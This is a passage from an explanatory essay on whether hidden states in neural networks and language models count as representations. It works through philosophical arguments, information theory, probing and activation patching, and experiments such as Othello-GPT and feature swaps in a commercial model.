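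Ramsey finds both kinds of representation in classical AI programs, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and very few in neural networks. He concludes that psychologists who adopt network models of the mind have moved back towards behaviourism without noticing. Some behaviourists, such as Clark Hull, also proposed inner states that connect stimulus to response, and Ramsey sees little difference between those states and what researchers now call representations. He thinks the network models could still be right, because it is an open question whether brains use representations. In a review of Ramsey's book, Sprevak adds that on this view researchers could carry on in roughly the same way without the word "representation".

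### A governor for steam engines

If Ramsey is right, a system can control something well without representing it. The standard example, from the philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, is the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle that carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

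An engineer could do the same job with a computer that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Such a computer would need a number that stands for the speed. Van Gelder argues that the angle of Watt's arms does not play this part. If the spindle turns steadily, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (l ω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms half a metre long settle at about 44° at 50 turns a minute and at about 60° at 60 turns a minute. But while the speed is changing, the angle no longer matches it. The arms also move the valve, so the angle influences the speed just as the speed influences the angle. Two linked equations describe how they change together, and van Gelder sees no need to add that one represents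 the other.

The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the governor works only if the angle carries information about the speed and the valve responds to the angle. He and van Gelder agree about how the machine works but disagree about what a state has to do to count as a representation, so further study of steam engines would not settle the matter. Van Gelder's point about mutual influence hardly applies to a feedforward network, since nothing later in the same-or-different network acts back on a.

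### Information and use

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions that researchers can test on networks. A hidden state represents a property of the input if it carries information about that property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

"Information" has an exact meaning here. The entropy of a variable X measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

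H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose that all sixteen inputs to the same-or-different network are equally likely, and let X be whether the first pair matches. It matches on eight inputs, so H(X) is 1 bit. Knowing a leaves no uncertainty about whether the pair matches, so a carries 1 bit of information about X.

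The single unit h1 carries less information. It is 1 on four inputs, and the first pair matches on none of them, so no uncertainty remains. On the other twelve inputs the pair matches eight times, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 0.918, or about 0.69 bits, so h1 carries about 0.31 bits.

Showing that a state carries information doesn't show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, we can flip the state between 0 and 1, let the rest of the system run, and see whether the answer changes. The table compares three of the network's states with the state for the first pair in the second circuit from the previous section. Nothing later in that circuit uses the first pair's state.

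| State | Information about whether the first pair matches | Answers that change when we flip the state |
|---|---|---|
| The sum a in the network | 1 bit | 16 of 16 |
| The hidden unit h1 in the network | 0.31 bits | 12 of 16 |
| The input x1 in the network | 0 bits | 16 of 16 |
| The state for the first pair in the second circuit | 1 bit | 0 of 16 |

Flipping a always changes the network's answer, because when a and b are each 0 or 1, the answer is "same" exactly when they are equal. Flipping h1 changes only twelve of the sixteen answers. On the other four inputs, h2 is already 1, so a rises from 1 to 2. The sum before the last ReLU then goes from −1.98 to −1.97 if b is 1, which still means "same", and from 0.01 to 0.02 if b is 0, which still means "different". Only a both carries the full bit of information about whether the first pair matches and affects every answer. The input x1 affects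 every answer but carries none of that information, because the pair matches half the time whether x1 is 0 or 1, and the state in the second circuit carries all of it but affects nothing.

Harding's third condition, that a can misrepresent, is harder to check. When the network runs normally, a is never wrong on these sixteen inputs. If we force it to 1 on the input 1100, the network answers "different", as it would if the first pair were unlike. Calling this a misrepresentation assumes that a is about the first pair, which the numbers in the table don't establish.

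Yetman proposes four conditions for a system S to have a representation R of a feature z:

- R carries information about z.
- S can exploit this information, so that its behaviour can depend on R in a way that fits what R is about.
- Exploiting the information enables S to behave robustly in relation to z, which means that small changes in the circumstances don't upset the behaviour.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

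Yetman explains the four conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk cannot exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink for a driver, because nothing the driver does with the map involves ink. The behaviour has to be robust, but it doesn't have to succeed. A driver who always holds the map the wrong way round reliably goes wrong, and Yetman thinks it would be odd to say this driver has no map. Yetman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

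### Usable information

Many researchers use the word "representation" without requiring all of this. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it into three levels. At the first level, any state that carries information about something represents it, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At the third, the state must actually affect what the system does. For example, neuroscientists say that an area of a monkey's brain represents the direction of moving dots, partly because interfering with that area changes the monkey's judgement of the direction.

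A hidden layer can put information about the input into a more usable format, but it cannot add any, because everything in it comes from the input. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals already contain information about which object someone is looking at, but in a form that needs much more processing. Researchers often test for a usable format with a linear decoder, which multiplies each number in a state by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total is above a threshold.

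The raw inputs x1 and x2 of our network fail this test. Together they determine whether the first pair matches, but no linear decoder can extract that information. With weights w1 and w2, the totals for the two matching pairs, 00 and 11, are 0 and w1 + w2. The totals for the two unlike pairs, 10 and 01, are w1 and w2. If both totals of one kind were above the threshold and both of the other kind were not, the first kind would have the larger sum, but both sums are w1 + w2. After the first hidden layer, a linear decoder can tell whether the pair matches, because h1 + h2 is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise.

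The three levels explain some of the disagreement about networks. An engineer who says a hidden layer represents its input may mean only that the layer's activity depends on the input, and Ramsey would not deny that. The unused state in the second circuit is a representation at the first two levels but not at the third. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. But Ramsey's relays count as representations even at the third level, because a relay affects what happens next.

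### Why networks are not tables

Yetman argues that language models need representations because the rival explanation fails. In that explanation, a model has stored an enormous table of patterns from its training text and draws its replies from it, partly by chance. Yetman interprets several well-known criticisms as expressing this view, including Emily Bender and colleagues' (2021) description of language models as "stochastic parrots". Like the sixteen-row table, such a table has no entry for a new input. So if a model does well on inputs it cannot have stored, it isn't just looking up answers.

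One of Yetman's examples is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on records of the board game Othello. The records listed only the moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. The model made legal moves up to 99.99% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained it again on records that left out a quarter of all possible games. When they tested it on ordinary games, including ones from the missing quarter, 99.98% of its moves were legal.

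The other example is a 2022 test in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were random. They then rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model is unlikely to have seen these pairs before, yet it scored 36%. These scores are low, but a table of memorised colours would have done much worse after the rotation than before it.

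The writer Ted Chiang has suggested that a language model is a blurry, compressed copy of the web. Yetman replies that this is compatible with the model forming representations, because a system may compress its experience by representing it.

These results are good evidence against a pure lookup table, but Yetman acknowledges that behaviour alone cannot establish representation. Suppose Maha is driving home by a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, and she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every road until she found the school, or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn". Yetman still concludes that representations are the best explanation of the models' success because there is no other serious contender. But Ramsey's relays are a contender. A circuit that counts ones gives the right answer for any string of 0s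 and 1s in our task without storing any of them. So ruling out tables leaves open whether the states that produce the answers are representations or relays.

In *The physics of representation* (2020), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack argues that networks pass Ramsey's test. He concedes that responding reliably to something isn't enough to represent it. Certain cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar, with electrical activity much like that of neurons, but few philosophers would say that they represent blood sugar in the way that a brain represents what we think about. He therefore offers several further reasons for counting the hidden states of image-recognition networks as representations.

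Poldrack argues from the number of possible images that any system that behaves intelligently must have inner states that reflect the structure of the world. A grey pixel can have 256 shades, so two pixels have 65,536 possible combinations. His photograph of his cat in a hat has about 1.5 million pixels, so the number of possible images of that size is 256 multiplied by itself about 1.5 million times. No system could store an answer for each of them, yet a commercial program from 2019 identified a cat in the picture with 99.5% confidence, although it had almost certainly never seen one in a hat. As with Yetman's examples, this shows that the program isn't a lookup table, but not that its inner states are representations in Ramsey's sense.

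Another reason to call a state a representation is that it can do its job when the thing it normally responds to is absent. Researchers have stimulated cells in a mouse's visual cortex and made the mouse behave as if it saw something that wasn't there. When others electrically stimulated face-sensitive areas in people's brains, the people reported illusory faces. But the firing pin can also do its job without its usual cause. If you take the gun apart and tap the pin with a hammer, it can set off a cartridge without anyone touching the trigger. A better test would be whether the system itself can produce the state when the thing is absent, as people do when they imagine or plan.

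Poldrack's strongest reason is that the network's structure matches the structure of the objects in its images. Objects have parts, and parts have edges. Early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to complex ones such as dogs' faces. The visual areas of a monkey's brain follow the same order, and researchers can predict the activity of the monkey's neurons from the activity of the matching layers. This brings networks closer to inner models, a kind of representation that Ramsey accepts. But two chains of relays could also resemble each other, so the match between network and monkey doesn't show that the network represents anything. For that, the network would have to use its structure as a model, as the car uses the groove.

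### Whether the conditions answer Ramsey

Taken literally, Yetman's conditions are met by the firing pin. Its movement carries information about the trigger, the gun's firing depends on that movement, and the gun fires reliably in rain or wind. Requiring a causal role excludes information that makes no difference, such as the map's information about ink, but the firing pin makes a difference. Since Yetman offers the conditions as sufficient, the pin would be a representation. Harding's extra condition may not exclude it either, because a dropped gun can go off by accident, and one could say that the pin then misrepresents the trigger.

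The results in the table above have the same weakness. Many staircases have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one always changes the light. The position of the lower switch also carries 1 bit about which way someone last pushed it, so the switch gets the same scores as a, but an electrician can explain the light without mentioning representation.

A stricter reading of "robust" would help. Yetman values representational explanations because they can cover many different cases at once. A squirrel may reach a bird feeder by many routes, and we can explain all of them by saying that it represents where the feeder is. A gun fires in the same way every time, so such an explanation has nothing to unify. Ward (2026) similarly proposes that a directive state, whose content is an outcome to bring about, is a representation only if it can contribute to that outcome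 through different sorts of behaviour. The firing pin fails a requirement like this, and the steam governor probably does too. The case that a is a representation also becomes weak, since one short calculation explains every answer the network gives.

a has a stronger claim to be a representation when judged by Ramsey's own two kinds. The network solves a problem about two pairs by first solving a smaller one about each. To explain why its second layer gives the right answer, we have to treat a and b as the results of those smaller comparisons, just as we treat the states of the calculator's inner adder as standing for numbers. The positions of the staircase switches are not the results of any earlier step. Ramsey associates this kind of representation with classical programs, but the explanation works equally well for units and weights.

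The networks that learned to add on a clock are a better example still, because nobody designed their method. They place each number on a circle and combine the positions, which works because points on a circle are related to each other in the same way as numbers on a clock. The circle therefore plays much the same role as the groove in Ramsey's car. The conditions that Harding and Yetman propose are less strict than Ramsey's, but at least some trained networks seem to meet his original standard. He could reply that these networks are exceptions, and that most hidden states in a large network are relays. To answer him, we would need to know what those states do, and nobody can work that out by hand in a large language model.

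## What experiments on hidden states have found

Researchers can record and change any number in a large network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. To find out what the hidden states do, researchers mainly use two kinds of experiment. In one, they try to read a feature off a hidden state, which tests Harding's first condition, that the state carries information. In the other, they change the state and see what happens to the output, which tests Harding's second condition, that the system uses that information.

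### Reading a feature off a hidden state

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some feature of the input, such as whether the first pair matches, from a network's hidden state. They run the network on many inputs, record the hidden state and the feature's value for each, train the probe on most of these examples, and test it on the rest. The linear decoder from the previous section is the simplest kind of probe, and it gets all sixteen inputs right on the first hidden layer of the same-or-different network.

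A more powerful probe can get all sixteen right by comparing the items itself. For example, a probe with two hidden units of its own, applied to the raw inputs x1 to x4, could learn to compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) and add them up. It would also get all sixteen right, but its success would not be evidence about the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a hidden state preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

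Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels. The control task instead assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

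| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at predicting parts of speech, but it learns almost all the random labels. Its high score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

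*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels make them unlike anything in language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal model for the task would simply memorise each word's label. A low control score may therefore show only that a probe is bad at memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.48% on random labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite.

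Another safeguard is to apply the same probe to an untrained network, whose random weights still pass on much of the information in its input. If the probe does equally well on this network, training did not put the feature into the hidden states.

A high score can also come from something simple in the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing each score with a floor, which is how well one can predict the feature from a simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is how well one can predict it from the whole input. What matters is the share of the range between them that the probe covers:

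(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's tests, a small transformer learned to combine the results of several scientific studies, which required inferring how much the true effects differed from study to study. Garg scored a probe of the hidden states by the share of the variation it accounted for. When Garg switched to a different kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The new data contained less to find, so the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the switch (0.63/0.81) and 82% afterwards (0.31/0.38), so the hidden states still captured about the same share of what could be found.

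Garg also re-examined four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the truth of statements, users' demographics and the Othello board. Some held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. Passing such checks still shows only that a state carries information, since even the unused state in the second circuit of our example would pass them all.

### Copying a state from one run into another

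Researchers can test whether a network uses a hidden state by copying that state from one run into another, which is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. They run the network on a source input and record the state. Then they run it on a base input, replace its state with the recorded one, and let the network finish. They make the same swap in a simpler causal model of the task and check whether the network and the causal model give the same answer.

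In the same-or-different network, suppose the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so a is 0 and b is 1. The output is ReLU(1 − 0.99) = 0.01, which means "different". The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. When we copy these two values into the base run, a becomes 1 and b stays 1, so the output becomes ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, which means "same".

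The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and it outputs "same" if the two variables are equal. When the first variable is taken from the source and the second from the base, neither pair matches, so the simple model also answers "same". The copied state cannot just have carried over the source's answer, because the source input on its own also gives "different".

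There are 256 combinations of a base and a source. If we copy h1 and h2 together, the network's answer matches the simple model's on all 256. If we copy only h1, it matches on 176. In the second circuit, copying the state for the first pair never changes the answer, so that circuit matches on 128, the number expected by chance. The share of swaps on which the network and the simple model match is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is 100% for all such swaps, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

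Copying has an advantage over the flipping test in the previous section. Flipping h1 to 1 when h2 was already 1 raised a to 2, a value that never occurs with inputs of 0 and 1. Copying h1 and h2 together inserts only values that the network reaches on some real input, although their combination with the rest of the base run may be new.

Researchers now often use both methods together. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out working will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the working succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. To check for this, the researchers also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did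 better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they detected more than position.

### A trained network for the same task

Geiger and colleagues built the same-or-different network to agree perfectly with the simple model. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested a network that learned the task from examples. Each item was a list of random numbers, and the network answered perfectly even for items it had never seen. The researchers searched for groups of hidden units that they could swap as we swapped h1 and h2. When they swapped the best groups, the network agreed with the simple model only 60% of the time, where chance was 50%.

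They succeeded once they stopped treating single units as the parts of the network. They explain why with a tiny network that works out whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1:

- h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
- the answer is "yes" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8

This network gives the right output for all four inputs. But if we take (0, 1) as the base and copy in h1 from the source (1, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network outputs "no". The simple model takes p from the source and q from the base, both of which are 1, and outputs "yes". The swap fails because each unit's value depends on both p and q.

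The hidden state is a point on a plane with coordinates h1 and h2. Without changing the network, we can describe the same point using axes turned by 20 degrees. The new coordinates are 0.94h1 + 0.34h2, which equals p, and 0.94h2 − 0.34h1, which equals q. If we copy only the new coordinate for p, the hidden state becomes (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the answer is "yes", as the simple model predicts.

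For the trained network, Geiger and colleagues used gradient descent to find the best rotation while keeping the network's weights fixed. With this rotation, swaps in the first hidden layer matched the simple model up to 100% of the time. They also tested a second simple model, which stores the first item and leaves all the comparisons to the last step. This model also solves the task perfectly, but swaps based on it never matched the network more than about 55% of the time. So the experiment distinguished between two accounts that fit the behaviour equally well.

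These figures are the best of three searches, measured on the same swaps that the search used, so the rotation might have created the structure instead of finding it. To check this, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks. The match was no better than chance on small networks, but it rose above chance on networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A flexible enough search can therefore find usable structure in random weights. The next section discusses a theorem about what such a search can find if researchers allow every possible way of matching.

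A state can behave exactly like a variable without storing that variable. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". They found a state that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies the other. But a second rotation split this state into two parts, one for "taxi" and one for "car", and swapping the parts separately worked 98% of the time. The state held the two words, and the rest of the network could compute the relation from them. When Geiger and colleagues tried to split the state for the first pair in the same-or-different task, they did no better than chance. The network trained on that task seems to have a state for whether the items match that no longer contains the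 items themselves.

### A board inside a model of Othello moves

The Othello model from the previous section is a harder test because its training data never mention what researchers looked for. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player must therefore know who owns each square to tell which moves are legal, and that can change many times during a game.

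In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single word such as "A4", with nothing to indicate that A4 is next to B4. Before training, 93.29% of the model's first choices were illegal, compared with 0.01% afterwards. A version trained on about 110,000 games between human players chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

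Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained model. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the model's best layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained model. That difference makes it less likely that the probes themselves had learned to play through the moves, though the textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises this concern about them.

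To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked a square and adjusted the hidden state until the probe classified the square as the other colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. The edit reduced errors from 2.68 to 0.12 per position. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, so the model cannot have learned the moves for each of these boards individually. On these boards, the edit reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06 per position.

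*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler way to read the board. It used linear probes to classify each square as empty, belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or belonging to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares, while linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%. Black discs are "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is, so recovering the colour means combining ownership with whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot do this, for the same reason it cannot tell from x1 and x2 whether the first pair matches.

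Because the probes were linear, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a scaled, fixed list of numbers to the hidden state. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, and removing a disc left 0.02. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also reported near-perfect edits. In Garg's re-examination, a linear probe for the board scored about 92% of the way from floor to ceiling.

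These results partly answer Ramsey. Othello-GPT uses the states for the squares together, and changing one changes which moves the model predicts elsewhere on the board, in line with the rules. These states resemble the groove in Ramsey's car more than the rod, because the model uses them in place of the board, which is not in its input. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) likewise accepts that the edits are evidence that the model has acquired a representation of the board that plays a role in prediction, but argues that calling this representation a "world model" adds no evidence of understanding.

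The inner board explains only part of what the model does. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probes got the whole board right and the earliest layer from which they could read off the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the whole board. Late in the game, most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so a cruder method may be enough. Yet edits to the inner board still worked at this stage, with 0.112 errors per position. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model uses several methods side by side to find legal moves.

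Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but when trained on only 2,000 games, they did so 33% to 77% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of their attempts failed even after training on all the games, more than ten times the rate expected if the second move were as easy as the first. Whatever the models have learned about the board helps them more in choosing the next move than in looking further ahead.

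### Many narrow rules

Othello-GPT seems to track the colours of discs with many narrow rules, whereas a programmer would write one short procedure for flipping trapped discs and apply it to every square and direction. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found hidden units that follow such rules. One responds when a player has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. A rule like this covers one place on the board and gets some positions wrong, so the model needs a great many of them to correct and supplement each other.

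Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. For each hidden unit, they trained a decision tree to predict the unit's activity from a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, these short rules accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 units. The model still predicted legal moves well when they replaced rule-following units throughout whole layers with the trees' predictions, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the same units instead.

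Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. A move to H3, for example, may be legal because of discs along a diagonal or because of discs along a row. They switched off the units for one such pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the cases that depended on the pattern and in 0.76% of the others. This tenfold difference shows that the rules do what they appear to do. But in most cases the move remained likely with the units switched off, so other parts of the model must also support it.

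Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models seem to do some arithmetic by combining many units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. Together, these units favour the right answer. This method is less elegant than the circles that small networks use for modular addition.

These findings support part of Landgrebe and Smith's complaint, since a collection of local rules may fail where a general procedure would not. But they are compatible with Othello-GPT having an inner board, because a model can build a board from local rules and still use it as a board. The narrow rules explain how the model fills in the board and picks legal moves, and the edits show that it uses the board.

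Chess has also provided evidence that a network can rely on more than narrow rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. In positions with a single clearly best line of play, a simple probe of the network's hidden states could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. In some positions, changing those states strongly affected which move the network chose. The firing pin in Ramsey's example responds only to something that has already happened, but the probed move lies in the future, so it cannot have caused the state.

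### Changing Texas to California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then identify the capital of Texas as Austin.

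To find out, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's inner activity using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. They looked at which texts activate each unit and identified a group that is active for Texas. The word "Dallas" activated this group, which in turn made "Austin" more likely. In the original model, they then replaced the Texas activity with the corresponding activity from prompts about other places. The model answered "Sacramento" when given the activity for California, "Atlanta" for Georgia and "Constantinople" for the Byzantine Empire.

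The swap changed the place but not the rest of the question, just as copying h1 and h2 changes the first pair but not the second. So the model has a state between "Dallas" and "Austin" that it combines with the request for a capital. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, which suggests that stored associations and the two-step route work together. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are among the clearer ones.

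Researchers often call such a group of units a "Texas feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" can mean either the activity inside the model or the property that the activity is supposed to represent. The experiment identifies activity that the model uses to get from Dallas to Austin, but it doesn't show whether that activity is about the state, the word "Texas", or the kinds of text in which the word occurs. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one right way to divide a network into parts, since different divisions may suit different purposes. For example, researchers who use more units often find that one feature splits into several narrower ones.

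### Good predictions without Newton's law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues obtained a very different result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton explained such paths by a force between each planet and its sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

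Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned anything like this law by training it further on a small number of examples in which the right answer was the force. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the transformer's answers. The formulas made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. When they applied the same procedure to a method that started from the true masses and positions, the program did find Newton's law.

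This is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without representing the law behind the data. Kepler likewise described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton published his law of gravity. But Vafa and colleagues tested what the transformer learned easily from a few new examples, and did not test every feature that a probe might read off its hidden states. The result is evidence against a representation of Newton's law, but the transformer could still have hidden states that encode the planets' positions and speeds without computing a force.

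Vafa and colleagues applied the same approach to Othello. They took models trained on Othello moves and trained them further to produce the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the right ones. Nanda and colleagues' probes read nearly every square correctly, which is compatible with this result because a model can carry information that it doesn't readily use for a new task. At each step, training rewards the model only for the next move, so distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves improves its performance little. The model may therefore use a hidden state that closely matches the board mainly to determine which moves are allowed, which leaves open whether the state is about the discs or the moves.

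## What causal tests cannot decide

Researchers conclude that a network works like a simple model, such as "judge each pair, then compare the two judgements", when swapping its hidden states has the effects the model predicts. This conclusion depends on how they match the network's states with the model's. In the trained same-or-different network, single units gave a poor match and rotated axes gave a perfect one. If researchers may match states in any way they like, perhaps every network can pass the test, and passing would then be no evidence of how a network works.

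### A stone that runs every program

Philosophers met this problem before anyone tested networks in this way. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the argument. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A stone observed from 12:00 to 12:07 is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly. We can call its conditions during the first minute s1, during the second s2, and so on up to s7. If A stands for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6", the stone goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method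 works for any other automaton, since we can group the seven conditions however we like.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990, when he wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the right structure. Both arguments count against the idea that having a mind consists in running the right program, since a stone would then have a mind too.

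Chalmers objects that Putnam matched the automaton only to a trace, the sequence of states the stone happened to go through in those seven minutes. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the stone might have entered a state that has no label. A program also has rules for states that it never enters on a particular run. If D follows C in the automaton, then anything that runs the automaton would go to D if it were ever in C. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that groupings such as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" are unnatural, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

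Chalmers then shows that an object can meet this stricter requirement quite easily. Suppose the stone contains a "clock", a part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the clock states A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, we label them C, D and whatever follows D. Under this labeling, if the stone had been in C, it would have gone to D. A clock and a dial are enough to implement every finite-state automaton that takes no input.

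His solution is to consider automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect each other as the components do. A stone with a sixteen-position dial, one position for each input, could match the same-or-different network's sequence of overall states. But the values for the first and second pairs would both be labels for positions of the same dial, so nobody could intervene on one value separately. We can do this in the network because h1 and h2 are separate from h3 and h4.

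Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes that unrealised possibilities matter. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, on which every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of an automaton over a limited time. This might trouble someone who thinks that a mind depends only on what actually happens in a system. It matters less for finding out how a network works, because the network, the lookup table and the stone can all go through the same states on a single run, and we can only tell them apart by asking what would happen if something changed.

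### Causal abstraction in one formula

Geiger and colleagues turn Chalmers's requirement into an exact definition. Let N be the network, M the simple model and i an intervention on N. Let ω(i) be the matching intervention on M, and let τ be a translation from the states of N to the states of M. M is a causal abstraction of N if, for every intervention i that has a match,

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(M, ω(i))

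If you intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, you get what the simple model produces under the matching intervention.

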